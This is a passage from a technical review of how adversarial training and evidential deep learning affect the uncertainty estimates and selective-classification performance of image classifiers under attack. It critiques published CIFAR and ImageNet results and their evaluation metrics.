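The attack also seems to have been weak. On three of the six pairs, the conflict-aware method accepted fewer unfamiliar images after the attack than before it. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, for example, it accepted 9.6% of the images before the attack and 3.2% after. An attacker trying to get these images accepted would have done better to leave them unaltered. A thorough evaluation would count an image as accepted if either version passed, so the true acceptance rate for that pair is at least 9.6%.

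### Attacking all the copies together

In the preprint, Barker and colleagues describe three attacks: PGD, FGSM, and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. Their descriptions of the attacks do not mention the transformed copies or the conflict score. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the classifier's loss on the untransformed image, so the changes they make may no longer fool the classifier when the system rotates the image by a few degrees.

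An informed attacker would look for a change r that works on all the copies. With T transformations, the attacker could minimise

(1/T) · sum over copies of loss(transformed copy of x + r, wrong class)

If the transformations are random, the attacker can draw new ones at each step and average the gradients. With five copies, each step takes about five times as much computation as in ordinary PGD, which is not a serious obstacle. The attacker could also add a term that rewards a low conflict score, because the attacker can compute useful gradients through rotation, averaging and the conflict formulas.

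A change that still works after rotation may have to be larger than one that does not, so the copies could make an attack harder, though the experiments do not show by how much. But the most resistant of the ten detectors tested in 2017 also relied on disagreement between repeated runs, and a better adaptive attack evaded it almost every time. Until a comparable attack has failed against the conflict-aware method, the method's low coverage shows resistance only to attackers who do not know about the copies.

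### Why evidential networks stop learning

The other repair concerns training. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, began with the problem of low accuracy on clean images. An evidential classifier with a ReLU output and squared-error loss reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 percentage points below a standard classifier.

They traced this to training images for which the network outputs no evidence. Training adjusts each raw output using a product of two factors: the effect of the evidence on the loss, and the slope of the function that turns the raw output into evidence. For the three usual functions, the slope at an evidence of e is

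- 1 for ReLU if the raw output is positive, and 0 otherwise
- 1 − exp(−e) for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU
- e for the exponential function

All three slopes vanish when there is no evidence. Pandey and colleagues prove that an image with no evidence for any class therefore contributes nothing to training, whatever its label. A standard classifier does not have this problem, because its gradient for class k is p_k − y_k, which is large whenever the network is confidently wrong. To let an evidential network learn from zero-evidence images, Pandey and colleagues add a loss term that rewards evidence for the right class. They also favour the exponential function, whose slope is larger than softplus's at any positive level of evidence.

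### A stronger penalty on wrong evidence

Pandey and colleagues note that the existing penalty on wrong evidence is designed to promote high uncertainty near class boundaries and far from the training data, which helps to prevent overconfident errors. A stronger penalty might be a good defence if this high uncertainty extended to attacked images.

However, an attacker's gradient also passes through the vanishing slopes. With the exponential function, if a heavier penalty reduces the evidence for a wrong class on a clean image from 0.1 to 0.001, the gradient through that output becomes about 100 times smaller. Higher vacuity under FGSM could then reflect a weakened attack, as may have happened with ReLU in the 2018 experiment.

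A strong penalty can also reduce the evidence a network outputs for clean images, so a designer must loosen the threshold to keep the same coverage.

The strength of the penalty could also matter for adversarial training. In the earlier three-class example, any penalty weight above about 0.13 gives the narrowly wrong output (5, 6, 1) a higher loss than no evidence. Adversarial training produces many images that are this hard to classify. A weak penalty lets the network keep evidence for wrong classes, but a strong one may make it stop giving any evidence for attacked images, and the vanishing slopes then keep it from learning their correct labels.

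To show that a change to the evidential loss improves security, researchers would need to use multi-step attacks that reward evidence for a single wrong class, and count the wrong answers the system accepts at equal clean coverage. The test should include networks that have had adversarial training, which Sournac and colleagues developed for evidential classifiers in 2026.

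## 2024 to 2026: adversarial training judged by what the classifier still accepts

Adversarial training reduces the number of wrong answers an attacker can cause, but a system that rejects uncertain inputs also depends on how confident the remaining wrong answers are. Early evidence on their confidence was discouraging. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network still averaged 81.4% confidence when it was wrong, and in 2021 Kopetzki and colleagues found that adversarial training had only a minor effect on Dirichlet-based classifiers.

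Two later studies used much stronger networks, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One reports that adversarial training protects uncertainty scores as well as labels, but the other reports that it can improve the labels while making the uncertainty scores worse.

### The argument that one defence covers both

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argued that a network trained to resist label attacks also resists attacks on its uncertainty, so it needs no special defence. Their theory covers two classes, A and B. Suppose that images of some kind belong to class A with probability z. With unlimited data, a standard classifier learns to output exactly z. Now suppose that an attacker can shift the output by up to β in either direction. The best output for an adversarially trained classifier is then

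q = z − β(2z − 1)

The adversarially trained classifier's output is closer to one half than z, the standard classifier's output. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the output is 0.74, and the predictive entropy is 0.57 nats, compared with 0.33 for the standard classifier. Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained classifiers are underconfident by nature. An overconfidence attack, which tries to lower the entropy, therefore has to lower it by more. An underconfidence attack is also more limited, because with two classes the entropy is highest at the decision boundary, and fewer images can reach that boundary after adversarial training.

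They acknowledge that the theory assumes two classes and a training process that has reached equilibrium. A more serious gap is that the theorem covers only clean images. In the same example, an attack that raises the output by 0.2 takes it from 0.74 to 0.94, which is above the standard classifier's 0.9 on the clean image. Showing a benefit under attack would require comparing both classifiers under attack. A higher starting entropy also does not by itself protect a rejection rule, because the designer sets the threshold from the classifier's own clean scores. If training raises all the entropies, the threshold rises too.

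### How far an attacker can move the entropy

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. For each image, Ledda and colleagues ran one attack to lower the prediction's entropy and another to raise it, and called the difference between the two resulting entropies the uncertainty span. They measured it for 23 adversarially robust classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, on 8,000 test images from each dataset. The attack was PGD with 150 steps, with the leaderboard's usual perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

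In the 2026 journal version, Ledda and colleagues report average spans between 0.34 and 0.92 nats for the CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the largest possible entropy is 2.30. They draw no firm conclusions about another classifier, with a span of 0.15, because its gradients are known to mislead attacks. For ImageNet, the spans are between 1.35 and 2.27 nats, out of a possible 6.91. An attacker can therefore change the uncertainty of these classifiers, but only over part of the possible range.

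The 23 classifiers are all adversarially trained, so their spans do not show how much the training helped. The journal version adds a test on segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, and includes one undefended network in it. The undefended network's average span was 2.64 nats out of a possible 3.04, while a robust network's was 0.25. The two networks also have different architectures, so training may not explain the whole difference.

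Accuracy under attack was a poor guide to the span. Three of the CIFAR-10 classifiers had almost the same accuracy under attack, between 63.4% and 63.9%, but their spans were 0.47, 0.61 and 0.92. A small network that ranked 13th of the 15 for accuracy had the smallest reliable span. Across the 14 classifiers with reliable results, the rank correlation between high accuracy and a small span was about 0.44, which Ledda and colleagues call slight.

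They also measured calibration. Before any attack, nearly all the classifiers were underconfident, as the theory predicts. For one of them, accuracy exceeded confidence by 39 percentage points on average. After the overconfidence attack, most of the CIFAR-10 classifiers were still underconfident, but four of the eight ImageNet classifiers had become overconfident, the worst by 28 points.

In another test, Ledda and colleagues mixed the 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images of unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100 and attacked only the unfamiliar ones, to make them look familiar. Without the attack, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart was between 0.82 and 0.84 for six large networks. Under an attack of strength 8/255, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of them and to 0.35 for the sixth, which was then more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. Ledda and colleagues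 see the first five results as a clear sign of robustness, because the ranking collapses completely in undefended networks. A system that relied on these scores would still accept many of the attacked images.

### What a small span leaves out

A small span is reassuring only if the clean entropies are well spread out. A classifier that gives every image the same probabilities has a span of zero, but its uncertainty score is useless. Four of the strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers had clean entropies spread fairly evenly between about 0.6 and 1.8 nats, and their spans were about 0.37 nats, almost a third of that range. If the overconfidence attack accounts for half of the span, it lowers a typical entropy by 0.185 nats. A threshold that accepted half of the clean images would then accept roughly 65% of the attacked ones.

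Such an attack makes the classifier accept some images it already misclassified, but the attack causes no new misclassifications. A full assessment must also cover the images whose predicted labels an attacker can change.

### Seven training methods as selective classifiers

Sournac and colleagues looked at those images in July 2026. They trained networks from scratch with six existing methods and with one of their own, keeping the architecture, data augmentation and training budget the same for each comparison. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a large and a smaller network, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. The main attack was AutoAttack at 8/255. The existing methods were:

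- plain adversarial training (AT), which teaches the network the right labels for attacked images
- TRADES, which learns labels from clean images and penalises any difference between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version
- IKL-AT, which works like TRADES but with a modified KL divergence as the measure of difference
- TRADES-EMFF, which adds an evidence-based way of combining several sets of features
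- AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP, which also perturb the network's weights during training, to make the solution less fragile

The main finding of Sournac and colleagues is that higher accuracy under attack does not reliably come with better uncertainty estimates. On CIFAR-10 with the large network, IKL-AT averaged 69.90% accuracy over clean and attacked images, against 68.05% for plain adversarial training. But its average AUGRC was worse, at 8.00 against 7.85 (lower is better). They also report that a system tolerating a 5% error rate could accept only 26% of predictions under attack with TRADES-AWP, 23% with IKL-AT and 18% with TRADES-EMFF. They conclude that under attack, uncertainty no longer separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

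The coverage figures are a warning, but the conclusion is too strong, and the paper's supplement contradicts it. Breaking the AUGRC into its components shows why.

### What the AUGRC measures

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) introduced the AUGRC to replace the AURC. The AUGRC is the area under a curve that plots accepted errors, as a share of all inputs including rejected ones, against coverage.

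There is a simpler way to think of it. Draw two inputs at random. The AUGRC is the probability that the first is an error and that the classifier is more certain about it than about the second. Let e be the error rate. If both inputs are errors, which happens with probability e², the first is the more certain one half of the time. If only the first is an error, it is the more certain one with probability 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction ranks as more certain than a random error. So

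AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

The first term depends only on accuracy, so a classifier that is wrong on 44% of attacked images has an AUGRC of at least 9.7%, even if its uncertainty score is higher for every error than for every correct answer. The table applies the formula to the large network on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation. EV-AT is the new method.

| Method | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | Part from error rate | Part from ranking | AUROC under attack | AUROC, clean |
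|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 51.6 | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 | 97.5 | 86.8 |
| AT-AWP | 53.6 | 11.64 | 10.78 | 0.86 | 96.6 | 85.1 |
| TRADES | 52.9 | 12.82 | 11.08 | 1.74 | 93.0 | 79.9 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9 | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 | 93.9 | 81.0 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2 | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 | 93.2 | 81.4 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4 | 14.03 | 12.33 | 1.70 | 93.2 | 80.1 |
| EV-AT | 55.4 | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 | 97.0 | 85.7 |

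The AUROC values in the table come from Sournac and colleagues' supplement, and the formula reproduces them to within a tenth of a point for AT, IKL-AT and EV-AT. The error rate accounts for between 85% and 95% of every AUGRC in the table, so the AUGRC under attack is mostly a second measurement of accuracy.

In this setting, IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP have the lowest (best) AUGRC under attack of the six existing methods, although Sournac and colleagues describe them as comparatively weak on this measure. IKL-AT has a worse overall average than plain adversarial training only because of its results on clean images. Averaged over the four kinds of augmentation, its AUGRC is 4.16 on clean images and 11.83 on attacked images, compared with 3.17 and 12.53 for plain adversarial training. AT-AWP, Sournac and colleagues' other example of degraded uncertainty, has the same pattern.

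The AUROC results still support their underlying claim. IKL-AT's average AUROC is about five points lower than plain adversarial training's on attacked images and more than six points lower on clean ones. IKL-AT makes fewer errors but separates them less well from correct predictions. Plain adversarial training has the highest AUROC in the table but the second-lowest accuracy under attack.

### Confident errors that an average can hide

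Sournac and colleagues computed the coverage figures on networks trained with AugMix, another kind of augmentation. The AUROC under AutoAttack for the same three methods was between 90.6% and 93.5%. A random correct prediction was therefore more certain than a random error over 90% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that uncertainty no longer separates the two.

Coverage can still be low. IKL-AT classified 55.4% of the attacked images correctly in this setting, so if it had ranked every correct prediction above every error, it could have accepted about 58% of the images at an error rate of 5%. It accepted only 23%. Out of 10,000 images, the 2,300 most certain predictions would include 115 errors. That is only about one in 40 of the roughly 4,460 errors in total, but it is enough to reach the 5% limit.

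These few errors are the overconfident adversarial errors that matter for a system that rejects uncertain inputs, and the AUGRC gives them little weight. Moving an error from the middle of the ranking to the top doubles its contribution to the AUGRC. With 10,000 inputs, the same move multiplies its contribution to the older AURC by about 14. Sournac and colleagues prefer the AUGRC partly because it is less sensitive to rare high-confidence failures. Coverage at a fixed risk is more useful here because those failures are the subject of this report, although the AUGRC is a sensible choice for comparing classifiers in general.

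Even that number makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because finding the threshold that gives a 5% error rate under attack requires attacked images with known labels. An operator who set the threshold on clean images would choose a looser one, since the network is right on 83% of those images and can accept far more of them at the same error rate.

The paper's discussion describes EV-AT's coverage as substantially higher but gives no figure. The comparison also leaves out plain adversarial training, which had a higher AUROC under attack in this setting than any of the three methods shown.

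### What AutoAttack hands back

Oddly, every method in the table ranks its predictions better under attack than on clean images. For plain adversarial training, the AUROC rises from 86.8% to 97.5%. A likely reason is that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to change the label, which also helped Pang and colleagues' results in 2021. If Sournac and colleagues scored the images AutoAttack returned, their networks had the same easier task.

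Their PGD results fit this explanation, since PGD returns an altered image whether or not the attack succeeds. Averaged over the four augmentations, IKL-AT classified about 60% of images correctly under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 56% under AutoAttack. Fewer errors alone would have lowered its AUGRC, so only a worse ranking can explain why it rose from 12.1 to 14.1 with one kind of augmentation and from 12.3 to 14.0 with AugMix. The formula gives an AUROC of roughly 75% under PGD, compared with just over 90% under AutoAttack. For EV-AT, the same calculation gives about 78%, down from 96%.

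These are estimates, because they combine an accuracy averaged over four augmentations with an AUGRC for two of them. EV-AT's PGD results also come from a supplementary test in which all methods use predictive entropy as the score, and its clean results were slightly worse there than in the main benchmark. These details can't explain such a large drop. An AUROC of 75% is useful, but it is far below the 97% a designer might expect.

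### Keeping the evidence still

Sournac and colleagues call their own method evidential adversarial training, or EV-AT. It combines an evidential classifier with the idea behind TRADES, that an attack should not change the output much. The output here is the vector of logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, η_k = ln α_k. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on a clean image to get α and η.
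2. Use PGD to search within the attack limit for an altered image whose η′ differs as much as possible from η. The search does not use the label.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the evidential loss on the clean image plus β times the difference between η and η′.

The evidential loss is logarithmic, a type that Sensoy and colleagues had found less stable than squared error. The penalty on evidence for wrong classes grows slowly, and its weight never exceeds 0.1, compared with 1 in the 2018 method. This keeps training from favoring zero evidence on hard images. With the loss −ln(α_y / S), the narrowly wrong output (5, 6, 1) from the earlier example has a higher total loss than an output with no evidence only when the weight is above about 0.15.

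EV-AT takes its difference measure from IKL-AT and, like IKL-AT, perturbs the weights. IKL-AT is therefore the method most similar to EV-AT, and comparing the two is the fairest test of the evidential part.

Why use logarithms? Sournac and colleagues prove that if no η_k changes by more than ρ, then

- each α_k changes by a factor of at most exp(ρ)
- the Dirichlet strength S also changes by a factor of at most exp(ρ)
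- each class probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2ρ)

A limit on η therefore restricts both moving the probabilities and inflating the evidence, the two ways of producing a confident error. For the clean image with parameters (28, 1, 1), an attacker can make class 2 draw level with class 1 by lowering the first parameter and raising the second until both are about 5.3, which requires a ρ of 1.67. The entropy is then high, so a threshold of 0.5 nats rejects the image. To get the wrong answer accepted, the attacker needs parameters near (1.7, 16.4, 1), which requires a ρ of 2.8. If the network limits ρ to a value between 1.67 and 2.8, an attack can change the label, but the system will reject the result.

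The lemma holds only if ρ is limited, which training does not guarantee. Training penalises the changes that a short PGD search finds on the training images, so η may move further on a new image or under a stronger search.

### Which parts of the method matter

On CIFAR-10 with the large network, EV-AT had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average AUGRC for each of the four kinds of augmentation. Averaged over all four, its accuracy was 71.84% and its AUGRC was 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for TRADES-AWP, the best existing method on this trade-off. EV-AT needs only one pass through the network at prediction time and takes about as long to train as IKL-AT.

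Sournac and colleagues then removed or replaced one component at a time. All the figures are for AugMix, and the attack is AutoAttack.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC under attack | Average AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EV-AT | 86.9 | 56.2 | 95.9 | 6.67 |
| Cross-entropy in place of the evidential loss | 83.9 | 55.2 | 93.1 | 7.88 |
| No weight perturbation | 87.0 | 50.0 | 95.1 | 8.21 |
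| No alignment of clean and attacked outputs | 39.3 | 1.0 | 90.6 | 37.67 |
| Alignment of α, without logarithms | 81.7 | 53.0 | 86.5 | 10.26 |
| Alignment of class probabilities only | 91.7 | 37.6 | 99.3 | 10.43 |
| Ordinary label attack during training | 87.6 | 54.9 | 98.4 | 6.38 |

The evidential loss helps, since replacing it with cross-entropy lowers clean accuracy by three points and AUROC under attack by almost three. Weight perturbation matters just as much. Without it, the average AUGRC is 8.21, worse than the 7.93 of plain adversarial training in the same setting. The benchmark compares EV-AT with three methods that do not perturb the weights, so part of its lead over them comes from weight perturbation rather than the evidential loss.

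The most surprising result is in the last row. Training with an ordinary attack on the label gave a better ranking and a lower AUGRC than training with the attack Sournac and colleagues designed to target the evidence, but accuracy under attack was 1.3 points lower. They describe their choice as a balance between ranking and accuracy. The result suggests that most of the benefit comes from aligning η, whichever attack produces the altered images.

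Two rows also show why nobody should choose a classifier by AUROC alone. Aligning only the class probabilities gave a nearly perfect ranking, but the network was wrong on 62% of the attacked images. Without any alignment it was wrong on 99% of them and still had an AUROC of 90.6%, the same as IKL-AT's. The few images on which it was right were simply ones about which it was very certain. (This version makes a poor stand-in for an ordinary evidential classifier, though. Its clean accuracy was 39%, while those that Kopetzki and colleagues trained reached about 90%, so something else had gone wrong in its training.)

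EV-AT's advantage was less consistent outside the main setting. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, the large network did better with IKL-AT than with EV-AT, with an average accuracy of 47.9% against 46.9% and an AUGRC of 17.5 against 18.0. With the smaller network on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training had a slightly lower average AUGRC than EV-AT for two of the four kinds of augmentation. But under L2 attacks of 128/255, EV-AT had a lower average AUGRC than IKL-AT, at 2.49 against 3.56.

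### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Some of the same training methods appear in both studies, with opposite results. One of the RobustBench classifiers that Ledda and colleagues tested comes from the paper that introduced IKL-AT, and its span of 0.35 nats was the second smallest of the reliable ones. Another, which used adversarial training on the original data alone, had a span of 0.82 nats, the second largest of all 15. In the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues, plain adversarial training ranks errors best and IKL-AT ranks them considerably worse. These results are compatible, but they are only a hint because the networks differ in size and training.

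Suppose one classifier gives correct predictions an entropy of 0.2 and errors an entropy of 1.4, and an attacker can move any entropy by 0.4 in either direction, a span of 0.8. After the worst attack, correct predictions have an entropy of 0.6 and errors 1.0, so a threshold can still separate them. A second classifier gives correct predictions an entropy of 1.0 and errors 1.1, and the attacker can move each by only 0.15 in either direction, a span of 0.3. The smaller span looks better, but the worst attack raises correct predictions to 1.15 and lowers errors to 0.95, which reverses their order. An operator should therefore prefer the first classifier.

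Adversarial training therefore seems to limit how far an attacker can move the uncertainty score, as Ledda and colleagues say. Some versions also bring the scores closer together, so that a smaller movement does more damage. Sournac and colleagues found this second effect in IKL-AT, on both clean and attacked images.

### The attack that neither study ran

Ledda and colleagues attacked the entropy without trying to cause new errors. Sournac and colleagues tested with AutoAttack and PGD, which target the label but not the rejection score. An attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted must change the label and avoid rejection at the same time.

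Stutz and colleagues ran such an attack against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in 2019 and found accepted errors for 62.7% of the images. Against EV-AT, the attacker would maximise ln(α_k / S) for each of the nine wrong classes k and keep the wrong answer with the lowest entropy. An image that the network already misclassifies with high confidence would need no change.

EV-AT might be more robust than the 2019 network because it trains against large changes in the evidence as well as changes of label. Its high AUROC under AutoAttack is weak support for this, since the attack did not optimize for confident errors and probably returned the clean image whenever the classifier's answer stayed correct.
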